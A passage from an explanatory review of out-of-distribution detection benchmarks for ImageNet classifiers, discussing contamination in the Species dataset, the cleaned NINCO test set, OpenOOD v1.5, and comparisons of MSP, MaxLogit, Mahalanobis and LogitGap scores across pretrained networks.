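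Real detectors can beat these limits, as the Mahalanobis distance did with 49.5%. This was partly because it rejected a quarter of the images that contain an ImageNet-1K object, compared with only 5% of ordinary ImageNet images. Some of those objects are small or half hidden, so they are harder to recognise than the main subject of a typical ImageNet image. Rejecting any of these images is still a mistake by the definition of the task, but the contaminated benchmark counts it as correct.

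This makes high scores on Species hard to interpret. In the comparison by Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, C-PEPR reached an AUROC of 96.7% on fungi, MOS 93.1% and MSP 73.4%. If most of the fungi photographs show mushrooms, the two leading methods were rejecting pictures of a class the network had learned, and a detector that handled them correctly would have scored close to 50%. Many of the photographs may not fit the class "mushroom", but no one has published a contamination rate for each group, so C-PEPR's lead on fungi cannot yet be taken as evidence of better detection.

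The 57.0% figure also does not apply directly to OpenOOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled from all of Species, while OpenOOD uses a subset of 10,000 images, which may be cleaner if Yang and colleagues filtered them. The subset's contamination rate is unknown without a description of the filtering or an inspection of the images.

### Overlap with ImageNet-21K

The inspection compared Species with ImageNet-1K, but Hendrycks and colleagues had said the dataset was separate from the larger ImageNet-21K. The overlap with ImageNet-21K must be at least as large, because any image that shows an ImageNet-1K object also shows an ImageNet-21K object.

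Bitterwolf and colleagues examined the overlap with ImageNet-21K for the 35 species they had chosen for their own test set, but did not count it across all of Species. For each of the 35, they checked whether any of the eight classes that an ImageNet-21K classifier predicted most often included the species. Most had a match. For example, ImageNet-21K has no separate classes for the marbled newt, the Central American tapir or the ruby octopus, but its classes "newt", "tapir" and "octopus" include them, so these species are not out-of-distribution for the classifier.

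In the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, MaxLogit did little better than chance on amphibians, fish, mammals and mollusks. Part of this poor result may be due to the dataset rather than the detectors, because the test counts it as a failure when a network confidently labels a marbled newt "newt", even though that label is correct.

Overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 35 species are not a random sample, because Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for challenging ones, and species that resemble a known class are more likely to be challenging. Fungi were among the better-detected groups even though they clearly overlap with "mushroom". Overlap alone also cannot explain why MSP's AUROC was below 50% on the animal groups, since images that score like ordinary ones move the AUROC towards 50% but not below it.

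### NINCO, a cleaned replacement

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a test set for ImageNet-1K called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which came from Species. The other classes include seven kinds of food, several household objects and three kinds of scene.

Each candidate class was first checked against the ImageNet-1K class names, using WordNet's descriptions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia. The northern elephant seal, for example, does not count as a sea lion, partly because it lacks the external ears that sea lions have.

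They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring workers. Because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind, their screen showed the five ImageNet-1K classes that a Vision Transformer ranked most likely for each image. They removed an image if an ImageNet-1K object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the labelled organism did not appear. Showing these predictions could have introduced a bias, since a person is more likely to overlook an object that is not among them. Any contamination left in NINCO may therefore consist mostly of objects that current networks do not recognise.

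This care limited NINCO's size. Most of its classes have about 100 images, and the smallest, a species of clam, has 31. NINCO covers fewer than 3% of the species in the original dataset. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the classes at random and argue that they could not have, because there is no way to sample from everything a classifier might be given. They recommend publishing the result for each class along with the average, so readers can judge which classes matter for their own use.

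They also released the 2,715 clean images left after they inspected the eleven older sets, including 172 from Species. Researchers can use those 172 to compare new results with earlier ones on Species, although with so few images, a single one changes a false positive rate by more than half a percentage point.

### The change in OpenOOD

Species no longer appears in the ImageNet-1K benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5. The benchmark's near-OOD group consists of NINCO and SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes), and its far-OOD group consists of the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how hard they are to detect, because ImageNet-1K is so varied that similarity in meaning is difficult to define. They describe the changes from the first release in general terms, as necessary for "fairness and usefulness".

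The new selection is only partly cleaner. Zhang and colleagues dropped Species and ImageNet-O, the two most contaminated of the four near-OOD sets in the first release, and kept the other two. But they added SSB-hard, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues had found ImageNet-1K objects in 41.6% of the sampled images. One of SSB-hard's OOD classes is "rainbow lorikeet", although ImageNet-1K has a "lorikeet" class.

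OpenOOD v1.5 averages the AUROC over the sets in each group, so SSB-hard accounts for half of the near-OOD average. Under the same assumptions as before, a perfect detector would reach 79.2% on SSB-hard and 100% on NINCO, for an average of 89.6%. Separate results for the two sets are therefore more informative than the average.

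## Independent comparisons of the score and of pretrained models

Hendrycks and colleagues compared MaxLogit only with MSP on Species, and tested only one Vision Transformer. Later researchers compared many more scores and networks, partly on cleaner images. Their results show whether MaxLogit beats MSP in general, and whether pretrained transformers can detect classes missing from their pretraining data.

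### MaxLogit and MSP on a ResNet-50

Both releases of OpenOOD include a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues included Species images in their near-OOD group, while Zhang and colleagues used only NINCO and SSB-hard. The table gives average AUROCs in percent. The feature-based score "nearest neighbours" measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of similar training images. ReAct caps unusually large values in the representation and then computes the energy.

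| Score | First release, near-OOD | v1.5, near-OOD | v1.5, far-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 69.3 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MaxLogit | 73.6 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| KL matching | 74.2 | 76.6 | 87.6 |
| Energy | 73.5 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 79.3 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.8 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

MaxLogit's lead over MSP on near-OOD images fell from 4.3 points in the first release to 0.4 in v1.5, though it still led by 4.3 points on far-OOD images in v1.5. The iNaturalist plants and OpenImage-O counted as near-OOD in the first release and as far-OOD in v1.5, so much of the original lead may have come from these easier sets. The averages combine Species with the other three near-OOD sets, so they do not show how much Species contributed. Yang and colleagues give the results for each set in a separate spreadsheet. The choice of images affected the nearest-neighbour method even more, which had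 the highest near-OOD result in the table in the first release and the lowest in v1.5.

These figures come from a single network. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and found the same pattern. MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP on near-OOD images (82.9% against 83.3%) and better on far-OOD images (91.1% against 90.1%). Both differences were larger than the variation between training runs.

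MaxLogit is also cheap. Like MSP, it adds almost no computing time or memory, whereas nearest neighbours needs stored representations of the training images.

### Results across 26 networks

Bitterwolf and colleagues used 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers to compare the scores on NINCO. They computed an AUROC for each of the 64 foreign classes and averaged the results. The table shows eight of the classifiers. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network, and DeiT3-B-384 is a Vision Transformer trained differently from ViT-B-384. CLIP pretraining trains a network to match web images with their captions.

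| Network | Pretraining | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B-384 | ImageNet-21K | 87.2 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| DeiT3-B-384 | ImageNet-21K | 81.1 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 89.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 87.9 | 87.6 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| ViT-B-384 | CLIP | 81.1 | 73.5 | 68.5 | 89.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | None | 81.4 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| DeiT3-B-384 | None | 81.7 | 76.4 | 66.6 | 86.9 |
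| ConvNeXt-B | None | 81.1 | 76.2 | 64.6 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 75.8 |

MaxLogit had a higher AUROC than MSP on only six of the 26 networks. The two tied on ResNet-50, and MaxLogit was worse on the other 19. MaxLogit therefore has no general advantage in AUROC, although its gain of more than five points on the pretrained ViT-B-384 is substantial.

The results depend on the measure. By FPR95, here the share of foreign images accepted, MaxLogit was better than MSP on 16 networks and worse on eight. It was better on all nine networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K. On DeiT3-B-384 with this pretraining, MaxLogit lowered FPR95 from 61.8% to 56.0% but also lowered the AUROC. This can happen because FPR95 describes one lenient threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds. At some stricter thresholds, MaxLogit must accept more foreign images than MSP does. Someone who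 can reject only very few ordinary images might therefore choose MaxLogit for this network, while someone who can reject more might choose MSP.

Two other scores were more consistent by AUROC. KL matching, which Hendrycks and colleagues had passed over in favour of MaxLogit, beat MSP on 20 of the 26 networks. Relative Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on all 26. It subtracts the distance to the training images as a whole from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which discounts features that are unusual for every class.

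Feature-based scores can fail on artificial images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested 17 kinds of these, such as plain colours and noise. With the Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained ConvNeXt-B accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while with MSP it accepted none. The ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. A blocked or broken camera could produce such images, so a detector with a high average on photographs may still be unsafe to use.

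### Why MaxLogit's advantage varies

Part of the variation comes from the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that, with the pretrained ViT-B-384, MaxLogit improved on MSP mainly for the easier classes and did about as well for the hard ones. The table gives this network's FPR95 for seven NINCO classes taken from Species.

| Class | MSP | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
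| Redbreast sunfish | 76% | 12% | 2% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | 59% | 28% | 8% |
| Dune thistle | 52% | 22% | 9% |
| Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo | 68% | 88% | 79% |
| Two-toed amphiuma, a salamander | 76% | 91% | 69% |
| Marbled newt | 90% | 94% | 82% |
| Galápagos fur seal | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The argument about similar classes may explain why MaxLogit does worse than MSP on the amphiuma and the newt. ImageNet-1K has several classes of newts and salamanders, and a salamander outside those classes can resemble more than one of them. The model then splits probability among them, which lowers the maximum softmax probability even though the largest logit can stay high. This kind of split can make MSP wrongly flag familiar images, but here it helps MSP flag an unfamiliar one correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test this explanation.

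The effect of switching from MSP to MaxLogit also depends on how the model was trained. ViT-B-384 and DeiT3-B-384 have the same basic design and size. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the switch raises AUROC by 5.3 points for ViT-B-384 and lowers it by 3.4 for DeiT3-B-384. Without pretraining, it raises AUROC by 2.8 points for ViT-B-384 and lowers it by 5.3 for DeiT3-B-384. The training method therefore changes the effect by more than eight points, and pretraining changes it by about two. However, a training method combines many choices, and Bitterwolf and colleagues did not vary them one at a time.

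MaxLogit combines the top probability with the overall size of the logits, while energy uses only the size. On all 19 networks where MaxLogit had a lower AUROC than MSP, energy's was lower still. On these networks, the size of the logits separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs less well than the top probability does, so including it lowers MaxLogit's AUROC.

LogitNorm is a training method that removes the influence of the logits' overall size from the loss. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached an AUROC of 91.5% on far-OOD images, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training with MSP. On near-OOD images, LogitNorm did slightly worse, with 74.6% compared with 76.0%. These results support a link between logit size and detection, but the experiment was not designed to explain why MaxLogit works on some networks and fails on others.

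*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), by Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer, proposes that detectors based on logits respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A redbreast sunfish would then be easy to flag if it activates few of the features the network has learned, while a fur seal would be hard to flag because it shares most of a sea lion's features. The hypothesis also predicts false alarms on familiar objects whose usual features are hidden or distorted.

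Zhang and colleagues observed such false alarms when they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of ImageNet classes to the ordinary images. MSP's near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other scores fell by more than ten points. William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky built a test set for *ImageNet-OOD* (2024) that contains new classes with as little change in image style as possible. They found that detectors respond more to changes in style than to new classes, and that recent scores bring little benefit for detecting new classes.

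These findings fit the familiarity hypothesis but do not test it directly, since distorted pictures could mislead a network in other ways. The hypothesis alone is also not enough to predict that MaxLogit will help ViT-B-384 and harm DeiT3-B-384; one would have to know how the two training methods changed the features each network learned.

### A score based on the gap between logits

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that MaxLogit ignores every logit except the largest, while softmax discards the logits' absolute size. With CLIP, they observed that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than foreign ones. To use the logits that MaxLogit ignores, they propose LogitGap, which is the largest logit minus the average of the others. A small gap marks an image as foreign.

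For n classes, this can be rewritten as:

LogitGap = n / (n − 1) × (z_max − average of all n logits)

LogitGap is MaxLogit minus the image's average logit, apart from a constant factor and the direction of the score. Unlike MaxLogit, it doesn't change when the same number is added to all of an image's logits. If every image had the same average logit, LogitGap and MaxLogit would rank images identically.

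Liang and colleagues also use a version of LogitGap with only the top N logits, because the lowest ones add noise. In the earlier example, the familiar image had logits of 10, 10 and 998 zeros, and the unfamiliar one had 8 and 999 zeros. With N = 2, the gaps are 0 and 8, so LogitGap ranks the two images in the wrong order, as MSP does. The order is correct only when N is at least 7. Liang and colleagues choose N using up to 100 familiar images and simulated unfamiliar ones, which they make by mixing the familiar images' features and adding noise.

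The LogitGap paper reports that LogitGap outperformed MaxLogit, energy and a softmax score in tests with CLIP, using few or no training examples per class. It also proves that LogitGap does at least as well as the softmax score, but only when the logits are divided by a temperature above 2(n − 1) before softmax, where n is the number of classes. This proof adds little to the case for LogitGap, because the temperature must be above 1,998 for ImageNet-1K, while ordinary MSP uses 1. At such high temperatures, softmax ranks images almost exactly as the full LogitGap does, so the evidence that LogitGap beats ordinary MSP has to come from experiments.

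Liang and colleagues say that softmax generally separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images better than MaxLogit does. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same for two CLIP networks fine-tuned only on ImageNet-1K, where MaxLogit's AUROC was about eight points below MSP's.

### Pretrained transformers on clean images

The best result on NINCO came from a ViT-B-384 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which reached an AUROC of 95.0% and an FPR95 of 27.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. The same architecture without pretraining reached 86.5% and 60.0%. These carefully checked images therefore also support Fort and colleagues' main finding that a pretrained Vision Transformer can be a strong detector when combined with a feature-based score.

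The result does not extend to transformers in general. The pretrained DeiT3-B-384 reached only 90.4% with its best score, while two pretrained convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-B and BiT, reached 92.5% and 92.2% with ViM. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's representation departs from the main patterns in the training data. With MSP, ViT-B-384 was slightly behind ConvNeXt-B. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that ViT-B-384's advantage lies in the structure of its internal representation, and that the exact type of pretraining has a large influence.

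Zhang and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and the related Swin Transformer, both trained only on ImageNet-1K. Both classified about 81% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, but neither was noticeably better at out-of-distribution detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detection scores suit convolutional networks better because researchers developed the scores on such networks.

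### How much does class overlap explain?

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the objection raised by Hendrycks and colleagues by dividing the NINCO classes according to whether ImageNet-21K contains them. They found a match for 55 classes, though sometimes only a very broad one, and no match for nine. If pretraining helps only because the network has already learned the foreign classes, it should help much more on the 55 matched classes than on the other nine.

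The study tests seven network designs both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table shows how much pretraining lowered their average FPR95, in percentage points, as calculated from the published results.

| Score | 9 classes without a match | 55 classes with a match |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| MaxLogit | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.2 | 13.5 |

Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference overall. With MSP and MaxLogit, pretraining helped more on the classes that ImageNet-21K contains, as expected from the overlap objection, but with the Mahalanobis distance it generally helped more on the classes that ImageNet-21K lacks. The ViT-B-384 was an exception, since pretraining lowered its FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance by 34 points on the classes that ImageNet-21K contains and by 25 points on the others.

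That 25-point improvement, from 56.6% to 31.7%, is the strongest evidence that overlap alone does not explain the benefit, because ImageNet-21K has no class for the images involved. But nine classes are a small sample, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups also differ in difficulty. Judging by their list of matches, three of the nine are plants and six are foods or man-made things, such as cupcakes, fireworks and high heels. Since none is an animal, the comparison does not measure how well pretrained networks detect animals they were never given a label for, which is where the networks did worst on Species.

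### Why Species gave such different results

With MSP, a Vision Transformer reached an AUROC of 53.7% on Species, and ViT-B-384 reached 87.2% on NINCO. With MaxLogit, they reached 61.9% and 92.5%. Both were base-size models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The choice of score is therefore not the main reason for the difference between the Species and NINCO results. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the Mahalanobis distance on Species, but on NINCO it improved on MaxLogit by only 2.5 points.

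The class lists differ more. On NINCO, the network had been fine-tuned to distinguish 1,000 classes, and the ordinary images came from those classes. On Species, it had to distinguish thousands of classes, many of them closely related, so it was probably less confident on ordinary images. NINCO's foreign images belong to none of the 1,000 classes used in its test, whereas those in Species include animals, such as the marbled newt, that belong to broader ImageNet-21K classes.

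The two results are therefore compatible. A pretrained transformer can detect images from many out-of-distribution classes when its classifier has few classes, and still do poorly when the classifier has many and some of the supposedly out-of-distribution images belong to them. Separating the effect of the number of classes from that of the misclassified test images would require testing the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier with all the ImageNet-21K classes, using only species that fit none of them, even the broad ones.

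### Models pretrained on web images

It is harder to check which species newer models were trained on. Researchers can check ImageNet-21K's list of classes, but CLIP was trained on captioned web images and DINOv2 on a large collection of unlabeled images. iNaturalist's photographs are on the public web, so these collections may include species from the Species dataset, or even the same photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked for overlap only with ImageNet-21K, and Zhang and colleagues did not report checking the CLIP or DINOv2 training images.

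Training on more images did not guarantee better detection. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, two CLIP networks with further training only on ImageNet-1K had best AUROCs of 90.0% and 89.2% on NINCO. Two others, with an extra stage of training on a large part of ImageNet-21K, reached 92.2% and 92.5%. All four classified ordinary images more accurately than the ViT-B-384 pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, but none matched its AUROC of 95.0%. These results suggest that seeing more kinds of object is not enough to improve detection, but the training methods also differ, so the comparison does not measure the effect of exposure.

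DINOv2 gave a more favourable result. Zhang and colleagues paired it with a simple classifier that its developers had already trained on top of it, and the combination beat a Vision Transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet-1K in all their detection tests. CLIP, used without any training on ImageNet, was much better than the same transformer on far-OOD images but showed no clear advantage on near-OOD ones. DINOv2 had no class labels during pretraining, so its success cannot come from having learned the names of the foreign classes, though it could still come from having seen similar pictures.

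Researchers could measure exposure directly for some models. One of the CLIP versions that Bitterwolf and colleagues used was trained on LAION-2B, whose makers released the image links and captions. Searching the captions for the 1,316 species names would give a first estimate, and searching for near-identical images would show whether any test photographs were in the training data.
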